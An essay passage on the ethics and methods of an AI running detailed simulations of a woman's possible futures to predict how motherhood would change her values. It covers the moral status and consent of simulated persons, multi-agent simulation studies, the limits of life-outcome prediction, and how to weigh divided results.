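This works well for an AI whose main job is something else. An AI designing a bridge can avoid modeling its engineers in detail and lose very little. It also works up to a point for Ana's AI, which has been asked to simulate a person and could hardly overlook the danger. But asking first only returns the question to Ana and the designers, who can't answer it either. Avoiding the doubtful cases means giving up the detailed runs the project was meant to produce. Yudkowsky's worry is more serious in subtler cases, where the AI believes it has found a harmless shortcut.

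### Precaution without a test

Several recent proposals suggest how to treat AI systems that might be conscious. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) argue that organisations should commit publicly to principles on this even if they don't study consciousness, since they could create conscious beings by accident. A company simulating parents only to sell advice about parenthood would therefore need such principles too.

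The strictest approach is never to create a system that might be a person. Wolfson describes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's policy of avoiding AI systems whose consciousness is uncertain, and Thomas Metzinger's call for a moratorium on artificial consciousness until 2050. For Ana, this kind of ban would have much the same effect as a nonperson predicate, since the AI couldn't run anything that might be a person. The ban would almost certainly rule out an emulation of her, and probably a good psychological model of her too.

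A less strict approach sets a threshold for the chance of consciousness. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) cites an argument by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that a chance of about one in 1,000 warrants moral consideration when the possible harm is severe. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) objects that any such estimate has a large margin of error. If designers estimate a 1% chance that a psychological model is conscious, but think the chance could reasonably be anywhere from 0.01% to 20%, they can't tell whether it is above the threshold.

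The same paper notes that the precautionary principle requires only measures with relatively small downsides. This limit matters less here than it would for a hospital or a power grid, because if the AI doesn't run the detailed model, Ana just has to decide about motherhood with the kinds of information people already use. It therefore seems reasonable to go by the higher estimates.

Mikeda replaces the single threshold with five kinds of evidence: consciousness, good or bad feeling, awareness of one's own thinking, a continuing life story, and agency. Stronger evidence creates stronger duties, from documenting design choices to protecting a system against termination or memory erasure. Mikeda offers two ways to combine the evidence, which could lead to very different protections for a psychological model of Ana. The first considers how many kinds of evidence are present and how strong they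 are. The model would have a detailed life story and plan ahead, so it might qualify for full protection. The second requires evidence of consciousness before anything else counts, so the model would receive almost no protection if researchers found none in its design.

Wolfson relies more on behaviour and gives some moral consideration to systems that show distress, express preferences or refer to themselves. Ana's counterpart would do all of this by design, but so would a language model playing a tired mother. Mikeda therefore gives more weight to how a system works than to how it behaves. That seems right for counterparts, because their makers build them to act like Ana whether or not they are persons.

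*A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) takes the opposite position, presuming that AI systems are not conscious without compelling evidence, partly because treating them as conscious could paralyse important systems and let people avoid liability. This concern is sensible for chatbots and medical software but weaker for a brain emulation, which would reproduce most of what scientists associate with consciousness in humans. Pausing one of Ana's runs also wouldn't paralyse anything people depend on.

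*Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* discusses ways to reduce the number of digital minds without prohibiting them. Governments could require extra evaluations and a licence for systems that seem more likely to have moral claims. Developers could also replace worrying features with others that do the same job, such as external memory in place of continual learning. That replacement would be difficult for Ana's AI, because a counterpart that kept notes about motherhood but wasn't changed by the experience would be safer but wouldn't show how Ana would change.

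### Safeguards for Ana's counterparts

The AI's safest option is to use only coarse models that a test has cleared. The table of averages and the program with 40 weights would probably qualify, but they leave out Ana's own response to motherhood. The designers would also have to check how the AI built these models, since it could have run detailed models of people while choosing the weights.

*Predictions for groups* reduce the need for detail, and Ana could ask about women who closely resemble her instead of women in general. But the group shrinks quickly as the resemblance grows. Suppose the AI has the records of 10,000 mothers and matches them to Ana on yes-or-no traits. Half the women share each trait with her, independently of the other traits. Matching on five traits leaves about 313 women. If 60% of them came to put the child first, the margin of error is about five percentage points.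 Matching on ten traits leaves about ten women and a margin of some 30 points. The AI could fill the gap by simulating more women like Ana, but if it did so in detail, it could create the persons that the group forecast was meant to avoid creating.

Arbital mentions running only happy or *non-suffering* people while humans work out what a person is. This would prevent the worst experiences, but it would also bias the result. Suppose 250 of Ana's 1,000 runs involve serious illness, divorce or depression, and only 60 of those 250 counterparts end up putting the child first, compared with 540 of the other 750. The full set gives 60%, but the pleasant runs alone give 72%. Ana could use 72% as a forecast for the case in which things go well, provided the AI told her that the figure covers only that case. The AI would also need to know which runs will be pleasant before starting them, or stop them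 at the first sign of trouble. Even a happy counterpart would still have a good life to lose, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a conscious AI that couldn't suffer might still be able to flourish and so might deserve moral consideration.

*Storing counterparts* instead of deleting them loses no information, because the AI has already finished the read-out. It also keeps a mistake partly reversible. If researchers learn in 30 years that the counterparts were persons, someone could restart them.

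Anthropic has set a limited precedent by committing to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also plans to interview models before retiring them. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. To preserve Ana's counterparts, the AI would have to save each one's final state as well as the original program. Someone would also have to pay for the storage and commit to restarting the counterparts.

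The AI could instead *let the counterparts go on living*. Ana could then also learn what they valued at 50 and 70. But if all 1,000 lived from 41 to 85, that would add 44,000 simulated years to the 10,000 in the original runs. Their homes and families would have to continue too, and many of the extra years would be painful. Asking for the simulation would then be somewhat like deciding to have 1,000 children. Mikeda treats each running copy as a separate subject, so the AI couldn't fulfill its duty by keeping one typical Ana. Running 100 counterparts instead of 1,000 would reduce the extra years to 4,400 but make the forecast less precise. Of all the safeguards for a detailed run, this one comes closest to treating the counterparts as people whose lives matter to them.

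### Whether Ana can consent for them

*Prior consent*, given by Ana before the runs begin, does not reduce the information they produce. She can certainly agree to let the AI use her memories and private records. Whether she can agree to what happens to the counterparts depends on her relation to them.

If a counterpart is a continuation of Ana, Ana's consent looks like a patient's consent to an operation. The patient accepts pain that she herself will feel when she wakes up. But she also expects to benefit from the operation, while the counterparts won't benefit from the simulation.

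If the counterparts are different people, Ana is more like a parent consenting for a child. Parents can consent to treatment that a child needs, but research rules generally give them much less freedom to enrol a child in a risky study that offers the child no benefit. Ana also has a conflict of interest, because she wants the answer for herself. On this view, even her sincere consent counts for little.

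Wolfson describes a circular problem with seeking consent from an AI. Researchers need consent to test a possibly conscious system, but they can't tell whether it is able to consent without testing it. Ana's case is easier in one respect, because if a faithful counterpart of her is a person, the counterpart begins with all of Ana's ability to understand the request and refuse it. The AI running the simulation could therefore ask her and treat a refusal as binding, without first settling whether she is conscious. If she isn't, the AI loses only one run of the simulation by respecting the refusal.

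Just after a run begins, the counterpart will probably answer as Ana would if she discovered she was the copy. The AI should therefore ask Ana beforehand what she would want in that case. If she says she would want to stop, the AI shouldn't start the run. If she says she would agree to it, the AI would still have to ask the counterpart again as the counterpart's life changed.

A counterpart who is asked for consent may live differently because she knows what the run is for. The women who withdraw may also be the unhappiest, which would bias the results much as running only pleasant lives would, though the AI could at least record who left and why. Consent also wouldn't be enough. Wolfson points out that the Helsinki Declaration, the international statement of ethics for medical research, requires research on humans to be necessary and valuable as well as consensual. Answering Ana's question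 would be valuable to her, but it is hard to call 1,000 detailed runs necessary when she could learn a good deal from coarse models and from talking to parents.

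## Simulating the other people in the experience

If the AI left out the other people in an experience, it would leave out part of what changes the person living through it. Ana's counterpart needs a child to become a mother, and the first year will affect her differently if her partner gets up at three in the morning than if he sleeps through. Marriage and friendship also change people through how someone else responds to them. A woman nursing her dying father may become more patient because he is frightened, or less patient because he is rude. A convert may join a church for its doctrine and stay because forty people brought her food when she was ill.

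Yudkowsky gives two reasons for including interaction between people in CEV instead of extrapolating each person as if alone in a padded cell. People do interact, so including this makes the extrapolation more accurate, and he also wants it to capture the social forces that make people nicer. He allows CEV to leave out influences it determines are not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

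For Ana, these two aims can conflict. If the AI replaced her critical mother-in-law with a kinder woman, the counterpart might become someone Ana would rather be, but the run would simulate life in a family she doesn't have. Since Ana is asking about her own life, accuracy should probably come first. Yudkowsky expects social interaction to be intractable to predict, but no more so than one person's volition.

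### Three kinds of cast

Simulating the other people takes the least computation when they follow a script. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) imagines that some people in a simulated crowd might run on very simple programs that make them wiggle and mumble "peas and carrots", as film extras supposedly once did. Others might replay the recorded behaviour of people from earlier simulations.

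Scripted figures could give the counterpart values that don't depend much on other people responding to her. She might come to revere a preacher she hears every Sunday, or feel tender towards a newborn whose cries are recordings. But the newborn stops being convincing within a couple of months, when a real baby would start smiling back at her. A scripted partner fails even sooner. If his next move depended on which of two things she did each day, his script would need more than a billion branches after 30 days.

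A second kind of cast responds only where the counterpart looks. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, calls these "shadow-people", humans simulated just well enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing suspicious. Hanson gives the example of a simulated party. When the main character goes for a walk, the computer erases the guests and replaces them with people in the street.

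This could work well for a colleague or a friend whom the counterpart sees once a month. She could become fond of them and loyal to them, and if they behaved as real friends would, their not existing between meetings wouldn't affect her values. It works less well for trust, which depends on what people do out of sight. Suppose her partner tells her in year six that he has been unhappy since the baby came. If the AI has tracked his unhappiness all along, it has been modelling him even when she wasn't with him. If it invents the unhappiness only when he tells her, his earlier behaviour won't have included the small signs she would have noticed and reacted to.

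Bostrom suggests that the person running the simulation could deal with such slips by editing the brain of anyone who noticed, or by going back a few seconds and trying again. Editing the counterpart's brain would be a poor choice here because the AI is trying to learn about her mind. Going back is better, but a mistake that surfaces after six years may require repeating much more than a few seconds.

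The third option is to model the other people in as much detail as the counterpart. Only this option could reliably produce values that grow out of a long shared history, such as the trust between two people who have hurt and forgiven each other. But errors in one model could still affect everyone else in the simulation. If the simulated partner is slightly too patient in every run, none of the 1,000 counterparts will learn how she behaves when he is less patient. The AI may also know the real partner mainly through Ana's messages and memories, which give only her side.

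Hanson notes that how much detail a part of a simulation needs depends on how much computation the detail takes and how much errors there would affect the results. This suggests simulating some people in more detail than others. A postman could follow a script, a manager could be simulated only during meetings, and a partner could be fully modelled. But the designers can't be sure in advance who will matter. A neighbour who only waves in year one might be the counterpart's closest friend by year four, and the AI would then have to invent a past for her that fits all their earlier encounters.

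### A child with no original

The AI can copy Ana's partner and mother, but her child doesn't exist. A child conceived in March would be a different person from one conceived in April, so there is no single child Ana "would have". The AI could combine her genes with her partner's at random, but it would still have to predict from those genes how the baby would sleep and what she would find funny.

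The choice of child affects the answer. Suppose that one baby in five cries for hours every evening, and that 40% of those babies' mothers come to put the child first, compared with 65% of the other mothers, which makes 60% of mothers overall. The AI would report 65% if it gave every counterpart the same placid baby, and 40% if it gave them all the same crying one. It therefore needs to draw a new child for each run, with each kind of baby about as likely as it would be for Ana.

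Even then, a counterpart who loves Mia loves a girl Ana will never meet. Ana can learn from this only to the extent that she would love whichever child she had. She seems likely to love any child, but less likely to change in the same particular ways with each one. A counterpart who gave up her job to look after a sick child may have learned little about what Ana would do with a healthy one.

A child is also harder to simulate with limited resources than an adult. The partner arrives with his character mostly formed, but Mia has to learn to talk and argue, partly from the counterpart. Researchers have built simulated children for narrower purposes, such as training interviewers and testing whether chatbots are safe for young users. According to *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026), researchers have not systematically studied how to take age-specific skills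 from data on real children and build them into an agent, and simulating one child from birth to age nine requires much more than that.

If Mia is a person, she is also in a worse position than her mother, who, like every counterpart, at least remembers asking for the simulation. Mia never agreed to it, and for her first years she was too young to agree.

### Up to 60,000 years of life

The earlier count of 10,000 simulated years included only the counterparts. Suppose that each run also contains Mia, Ana's partner, her mother, her sister and a close friend, all modelled in full for the whole ten years. With six people in each run, the total is

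1,000 runs × 10 years × 6 people = 60,000 years,

or 750 lifetimes of 80 years. This is an upper limit, since Mia is born during the run and Ana's mother may die before the end of it. The table assumes that the counterpart is a person and shows how the totals depend on who else is.

| Who else in the run is a person | Years lived by persons | Persons whose lives end with the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,000 | 1,000 |
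| The partner and Mia | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| All five others | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| A religious community of 200 | 2,010,000 | 201,000 |

The earlier formula for expected years can include the cast. If q₀ is the probability that the counterpart is a person and q₁ to q₅ are the probabilities that each of the five cast members is, the expected number of years is 10,000 × (q₀ + q₁ + … + q₅). With 10% for the counterpart and 1% for each cast member, the total is 1,500 years. But the cast members' probabilities may be higher. Bostrom says it isn't clear how much less computation shadow-people would need than fully simulated ones, or even whether something could behave exactly like a human without being conscious.

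Modelling the cast only when they are with the counterpart reduces the years they live more than the number of deaths. If the AI runs each partner for six hours a day, the 1,000 partners live for a total of 2,500 years instead of 10,000, but all 1,000 still die when the runs stop. The cast members are also affected by other people, as the partner's mood depends on his boss. If each of the five cast members needed five more people modelled in full detail, the run would contain 31 people, including the counterpart.

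### Whether the real people have to agree

Ana can give the AI her own memories, but her partner and sister haven't offered theirs. *AI Automatons* (2025) distinguishes simulations of a specific individual from simulations of a group or of general human traits. A simulation of Ana's own mother copies a specific person, who may have a right to refuse. If the AI instead builds a grandmother from surveys of grandmothers, no individual has an obvious right to refuse.

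People imagine their relatives all the time without permission, and Ana may already have pictured her partner with a baby. Building a rough model of him only from what she remembers isn't very different. The case for asking his permission becomes much stronger if the AI uses his messages or medical history, and stronger still if the model might be a person.

Even the records that Ana owns contain private information about other people. *Who are you?* (2026), which describes an AI built to imitate someone from their conversations, gives the examples of a family member's address and a friend's sexual history. The AI's developers removed third parties' names, which helped protect those people but could limit what the AI could recall. Ana's records would be used to simulate her sister, so removing her sister from them would defeat the purpose.

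According to *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed conditions under which a digital duplicate of someone is permissible. The person must give informed consent to the duplicate's creation and continuing use. The duplicate must do some good, and its makers must limit the harm and be open with anyone who deals with it. It also shouldn't replace the real person where their presence is needed. The counterpart deals with the duplicate partner every day, so openness would mean telling her that he is a duplicate.

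*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* also asks whether people can withdraw their consent later. Suppose Ana's partner leaves her and asks for every model of himself to be deleted. That would be a reasonable request about his data, but if the models are persons, deleting them would kill 1,000 people who remember being him.

He might also object to what Ana learns. If the simulated partner leaves in 300 of the 1,000 runs, Ana may resent her real partner for something he hasn't done. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns of "simulation without participation", where institutions predict how people will react instead of involving them. Its main example is a clinic that tests treatments on a model of a patient and then acts on the real patient. Similarly, Ana might consult the model about night feeds when she could ask her partner. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the people in such simulations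 usually can't see or correct the systems that represent them. Letting Ana's partner inspect his model would partly address that complaint and probably make the model more accurate.

Ana could avoid all this with an invented partner, but then the AI would have trouble showing that he was realistic. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) argues that a social simulation can't be provably realistic without data from real people. It seems sensible to ask the few people who matter most, and to use invented figures in place of those who refuse or can't be asked. If her mother refused, Ana would have to accept that and learn less about how a baby would change their relationship.

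### What multi-agent simulations have shown

Researchers have already used language models to simulate many characters together. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) filled a small virtual town with 25 of them. Each started with a paragraph of background, kept a record of what it observed, drew broader conclusions from the record and planned its day. Over two simulated days, news of a Valentine's Day party spread from its host, Isabella, to 12 others, and five of them came. The study measured relationships by the proportion of pairs who knew of each other, which rose from about 17% to 74%. This measure included acquaintances as well as friends.

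In a separate test, 100 people ranked the characters' answers to interview questions as more believable than answers that human crowdworkers wrote in the same roles. But a simulated partner may be believable without behaving as Ana's partner would. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis" in the field, partly because many studies rely on plausibility ratings, which don't show whether a model behaves as a given individual would. The town's characters were also too polite. One wife often greeted her husband formally and ended their talks with "It was good talking to you as always". If Ana's counterpart were married to someone like that, the simulation wouldn't show much about how Ana handles a quarrel.

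Later projects are far larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the growth from that town to societies of a million agents. But larger simulations can model each agent in less depth. One run of *SocioVerse2* (2026) simulated 19,235 agents over 15 steps with about 275,000 language model calls, less than one per agent per step.

*RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which simulates couples, comes closer to what Ana needs. It turned surveys of real couples into a 200- to 300-word description of each partner, then put the simulated partners through turning points such as a relocation or a serious argument. At each decision, the model playing a partner chose from three or four options. Each scene between two people took 34 calls. After simulating each couple five times, the system predicted whether the real couple would still be together two years after the survey. It was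 right for 65 of 101 couples (64.4%), compared with 48.5% for a prediction from the descriptions alone.

This is some evidence that simulating how two people interact adds information. But the comparison was with a method that did no better than a coin toss, and the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 29 percentage points. In *Love First, Know Later* (2025), which also used language models to predict how couples would fare, a standard statistical method predicted divorce better, scoring 0.95 out of 1 against 0.90. Yue and colleagues' list of what their simulation leaves out includes family influence, ill health and work stress, which are much of what happens to new parents.

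Neither project tried to predict what the partners would come to value. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) did track the values of 1,238 characters based on respondents to the World Values Survey. The characters held 3,895 conversations on subjects such as retirement age and remote work, and another language model judged what values each one expressed. On the strict measure, 32.1% to 44.6% of characters expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations, across the three models tested. Only 1.9% to 6.4% then drifted over the later conversations.

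Many characters had the wrong values from the start, so low drift did not mean that they matched their assigned profiles. Moderates did especially badly. The share with balanced values on both of the survey's main scales was 19.8% in the assigned profiles and between 6.6% and 13.0% at the end. Ana's mother, assigned moderate values, might become a staunch traditionalist before the baby arrived. Newer models may do better, but any change in the characters' values also depended partly on a language model's guess about how conversations affect people. After each conversation, the model wrote a summary that included its estimate of how the character's values had changed, and the character's later conversations drew on this summary. Atif and colleagues don't claim that their characters change as humans do over time.

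Small design choices can matter too. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. They described the same strategic character in a paragraph, a list or a table. The format alone changed one model's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's by one point. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) points out that in a longer simulation, one character's output becomes part of another's memory, so the effect can spread. Whether the simulated partner shares the night feeds might therefore depend on whether his profile is written as a paragraph or a list. Ana's AI could check by rewording the profiles and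 running the decade again, though with a detailed cast it would have to create everyone again.

None of these studies compares how a relationship changes a character's values with how it changes a real person's. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) tests the reverse effect, whether characters with similar values come to trust each other more. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (2025) criticises existing simulations for neglecting how people and their surroundings change each other, which is central to the relationship between a mother and her child.

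Isabella, the host of the party in Park's town, comes closest to being a character changed by the people around her. Other characters kept suggesting ideas that didn't suit her, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely said no. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause was the training that makes language models agreeable, though real friends also pass on their interests this way. If the training was the cause, a counterpart built the same way might come to love motherhood mainly because everyone around her expected her to.

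## Why different runs can end in different values

A counterpart whose friends all adore their babies may come to see motherhood differently from one whose friends all work late. Suppose the AI makes each of Ana's 1,000 counterparts, at 41, choose whether family or career matters more to her, and 620 choose family while 380 choose career. Every counterpart was supposed to be the same woman, so Ana needs to know why they disagree before she can decide what to do.

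### Three sources of disagreement

Part of the disagreement may come from what the AI doesn't know about Ana. She has spent so little time with small children that nobody knows how patient she would be with her own, so the AI makes half the counterparts patient and half impatient. Suppose 80% of the patient ones put family first, compared with 44% of the impatient ones. The average of 62% is wrong for both groups. Looking after her nephew for two weeks might give Ana some idea of which group she belongs to.

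Chance events during the ten years also matter. Of the 500 patient counterparts, 100 still rank career first. Perhaps one had an inspiring new manager and another had a baby who slept badly. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued in 1982 that chance encounters play a prominent part in people's lives. Macmillan Learning's *The Hidden Third Force That Shapes Lives, and History* recounts that he met his wife because he happened to be playing golf behind her. An editor who came to hear him lecture on the subject later married the woman he happened to sit beside. Bandura thought psychology could do little to predict when such meetings would occur, but could help predict their effects. Similarly, Ana's AI can't predict whether she will make a close friend in a clinic waiting room, but it might be able to estimate how such a friendship would change her.

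The order of events can also change their effects. A counterpart who is promoted a year before Mia is born has already learned to enjoy running a team by the time of the birth, while one who is promoted when Mia is six has already arranged her life around school hours. This resembles the order effects in Sobel's serial design, but within a single life. An early critic of CEV similarly argued that someone's mood when she hears an argument may affect whether she trusts it, and so which later arguments persuade her.

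The AI can separate these sources by changing one thing at a time. It can keep the counterparts' patience fixed and vary their luck, or replay the events of one run in a different order. In the example, the variation in the final ranking divides as follows:

total variance = variance between the two kinds of Ana + average variance within each kind

0.236 = 0.032 + 0.203 (rounded)

Finding out how patient Ana is would therefore remove only about 14% of the variance, although it would move her forecast by 18 percentage points. The rest comes from chance, the order of events and anything else the AI doesn't know about her. If the order matters, Ana can plan around it, for example by trying for the promotion before she tries for a baby. But each fully detailed replay of the simulation might create another person.

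### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky's notion of spread covers all of these sources. In his example, a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and the outcome might depend on quantum randomness, on a fact the AI lacks, or on a calculation too long for the AI to finish. Combining these makes sense when the AI is deciding how confidently to act, but it is less helpful when the AI is deciding what to do next, because more information about Ana would reduce only the spread that comes from missing facts.

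The counterparts could split 620–380 even if each is completely sure of her ranking and none contradicts herself by envying whichever life she didn't choose.

Distance, or how hard it would be to explain a result to the present Ana, can also vary between runs. She would easily understand a counterpart who came to dislike her job because the commute became unbearable, but might need years of experience to understand one who stopped caring about professional success. Yudkowsky calls the person's actual decision "ground zero". He treats all three measures as makeshift and intends to replace them when he has a better theory.

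A person's wish to become better can make the spread larger or smaller. The spread can grow if she hasn't decided what kind of person to be, since that may affect hundreds of her other choices. It can shrink if becoming better would settle a choice. Someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if she were nicer, predictably move to Australia. If the counterparts differ mainly because Ana hasn't decided how ambitious she wants to be, the difference comes from a decision she still has to make, not from a fact missing from the AI's records.

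The different possible Freds would probably write different AIs after years of education, but they still have something in common. Yudkowsky points out that even today's Fred, who doesn't know what a paperclip is, would object to an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. People who disagree on a complicated question can still agree on many simpler ones, and the same may be true of Ana's counterparts.

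### What more runs can settle

If p is the share of runs that end with family first and N is the number of runs, the 95% margin of sampling error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

For 620 runs out of 1,000, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the AI's model implies a figure of roughly 59% to 65%. The margin falls to about one point with 10,000 runs and a tenth of a point with a million. The AI would then know precisely how divided the counterparts are, but about 38% of them would still rank career first.

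The margin also takes no account of mistakes that every run shares, such as the earlier example of a model that overestimates how quickly Ana recovers from a bad night. If such a mistake shifts the result by b, the typical error is

√(b² + p(1 − p)/N)

When b is 10 percentage points, the typical error is 10.1 points with 1,000 runs and 10.0 points with a million.

The runs themselves would not reveal such a mistake. The designers could build several models of Ana in different ways and compare the results, which would expose an error present in only some of the models. Research on predicting people's lives suggests that this check is weaker than it sounds.

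### How predictable lives are

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American families when the child was 15. The outcomes included the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether the main carer had lost a job. Entrants received data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They could also see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers kept the rest of the outcomes for scoring.

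A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant predicting no better than guessing the average for every family. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. The winning entries were only somewhat better than a simple model with four variables. These scores are hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes when some are more common than others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* proposes an alternative measure meant to help with this.

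The 160 teams used many different methods but made similar mistakes. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. So if ten teams each built a model of Ana and all got about 62%, they could easily all be wrong in the same way.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. Some of the reasons were events that happened after the data ended. Bella's father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles spent the one term whose grades counted attending online school from his basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and it recovered after his mother banned him from the basement. No record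 from before Charles was ten could have included that term. In other cases, the survey had missed something that already existed and that better records could have included, such as the elderly neighbour who got a girl called Lola ready for school each morning.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a much larger test on the same families. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than the average. Some outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53) and whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent (0.63). Outcomes about parents had a median of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those about the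 teenagers, and measures that combined several answers did better than single ones. This is mildly encouraging for Ana, who is an adult asking a broad question. The researchers note that they didn't test newer methods, which might do better.

Researchers have had more success with a question closer to Ana's. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The best model using survey data identified 66% of those who did, and 91% of the people it picked had a child. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76. The best model using government records on millions of people scored 0.59, although births were less common in that group. A language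 model trained on people's life histories scored 0.57.

Just asking people whether and when they intended to have a child gave a score of 0.64. An AI might therefore learn more about Ana by asking her good questions than by collecting more of her tax records. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the chance involved in conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception. Even a model with all the other relevant information would score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey group, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The true limit is probably lower, because the simulation left out luck in work, health and relationships.

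Personal writing may contain information that surveys miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, though its results may not hold for people growing up now. Like the other studies, it mostly predicted circumstances and abilities, not what people would later value. A mother's values might be steadier than her income, or they might depend on events nobody can foresee.

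If Ana's AI predicted no better than the entrants in the Fragile Families Challenge, its forecasts for individual women should stay fairly close to the average. Suppose 62% of women like Ana end up putting family first and the AI's probabilities are accurate. Its forecasts would typically differ from 62% by about 22 percentage points with a score of 0.2, and by about 11 with a score of 0.05. An AI would need much better evidence than anyone has today to justify telling Ana she had a 97% chance of putting family first.

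### Wei Dai's objection

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has written about whether an AI could learn a person's utility function, a complete and consistent ranking of possible outcomes. One way to try would be to place her in many virtual environments, with false memories of how she got there, and observe her choices. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, responded to Shah that different life experiences would make her a different person with different values. The observations would then describe many people, and no single utility function would fit them all. This objection would apply even if the simulator were perfect.

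For example, the AI might give one counterpart memories of growing up in a fishing village and another memories of raising four children from the age of 19. Both might make sensible choices, but it isn't clear why either would be evidence about the woman who asked the question.

Shah first replied that the AI could start from the present, keeping all of the person's real memories and adding only experiences that begin now. Ana's runs already work this way, which excludes the woman from the fishing village. But the 620–380 split remains because it arises after age 31. The starting point is also somewhat arbitrary, since Ana might have had a different range of futures if she had asked at 25.

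Wei Dai suggested learning in two stages. The AI would first find out how the person wants her life to go, for example whether she wants time to think and freedom from manipulation. It would then learn her values only from lives that go that way. Shah pointed out that this assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want their lives to go, and Wei Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about his own. The suggestion still seems useful for Ana, who could exclude runs in which her partner pressures her into giving up work, because she already rejects that way of changing her mind. But if she excluded every run in which she has bad luck, the forecast would be too optimistic.

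Another participant proposed that an AI could learn the range of values people reach and how experience leads to each. Ana asked what she would value after becoming a mother. She would not get a single answer, but a reply such as "family first in about 62% of cases, more often if you turn out to be patient" would still tell her what she most needs to know. It would be much less useful to an AI designed to maximise one utility function on her behalf. Shah accepted that if experience does make people different in this sense, any plan to find someone's one true utility function faces a serious problem.

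A defender of CEV imagined 1,000 copies of Paul Christiano living together in comfort and discussing what an AI should do until a large majority agreed. Slightly different groups might choose very different futures, but the defender would be fairly happy with one of those futures picked at random. That is reasonable when the alternative is a disaster. Ana could take a similar view if both kinds of counterpart led good lives, but the AI would need more evidence of this than their contentment, since people often adapt to the life they have.

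Wei Dai's objection therefore shows that we can't extract one complete set of values from staged experiences. We can still learn something from them, because a report can record which values followed from which experiences.

### What to do with a divided result

Sobel raised a related objection to ideal advisers, called "too many voices". If a person has many informed selves who disagree, it is unclear which should speak for her. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that there is no such thing as too many voices, only a limit on how many the available hardware can model. His reply addresses the number of voices but not how much weight each should get.

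Suppose that Ana has decided to have a child and wants to know what to do about her job. She could leave it, stay full-time, or take a year's leave with the right to return. Each group of counterparts rates these options out of 10:

| | Leave the job | Stay full-time | Take a year's leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 family-first counterparts | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 380 career-first counterparts | 0 | 10 | 7 |
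| Average weighted by runs | 6.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 |

Under *majority rule*, Ana would leave her job because 620 counterparts like that option best. The rule doesn't account for how bad the other 380 think leaving would be. An error in the model could also easily turn a minority into a majority.

*Weighting by probability* favours the year's leave. It takes account of how strongly the counterparts feel, but assumes that a point means the same to both groups. If a career-first counterpart's point were worth only a third as much, the method would favour leaving the job. The weights also have to match the probability of each life, so if the AI ran extra simulations of serious illness to study it, each one would have to count for less. The method is harder to apply to the original question of whether to have a child at all, because the probability that Ana becomes a mother depends on her decision.

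Bostrom's *parliament* doesn't need a common scale. He proposed it for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and Yudkowsky calls it the best model so far for handling many voices. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before voting. If 62 delegates put family first and 38 put career first, the larger group could win every vote and would have no reason to compromise. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equaled its share of the vote, even though the option with the most votes wins.

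If each group voted for its favourite, the family-first delegates would expect 0.62 × 10 + 0.38 × 4 = 7.7 points on their own scale, and the career-first delegates would expect 0.38 × 10 = 3.8 on theirs. A year's leave gives them 8 and 7, so both groups should agree to it. They would still agree if the model were mistaken and the right number of family-first runs were 420 instead of 620, although Ana would then stay full-time under majority rule. A parliament can't always find an option this good, and some choices, such as whether to have a child, allow little compromise.

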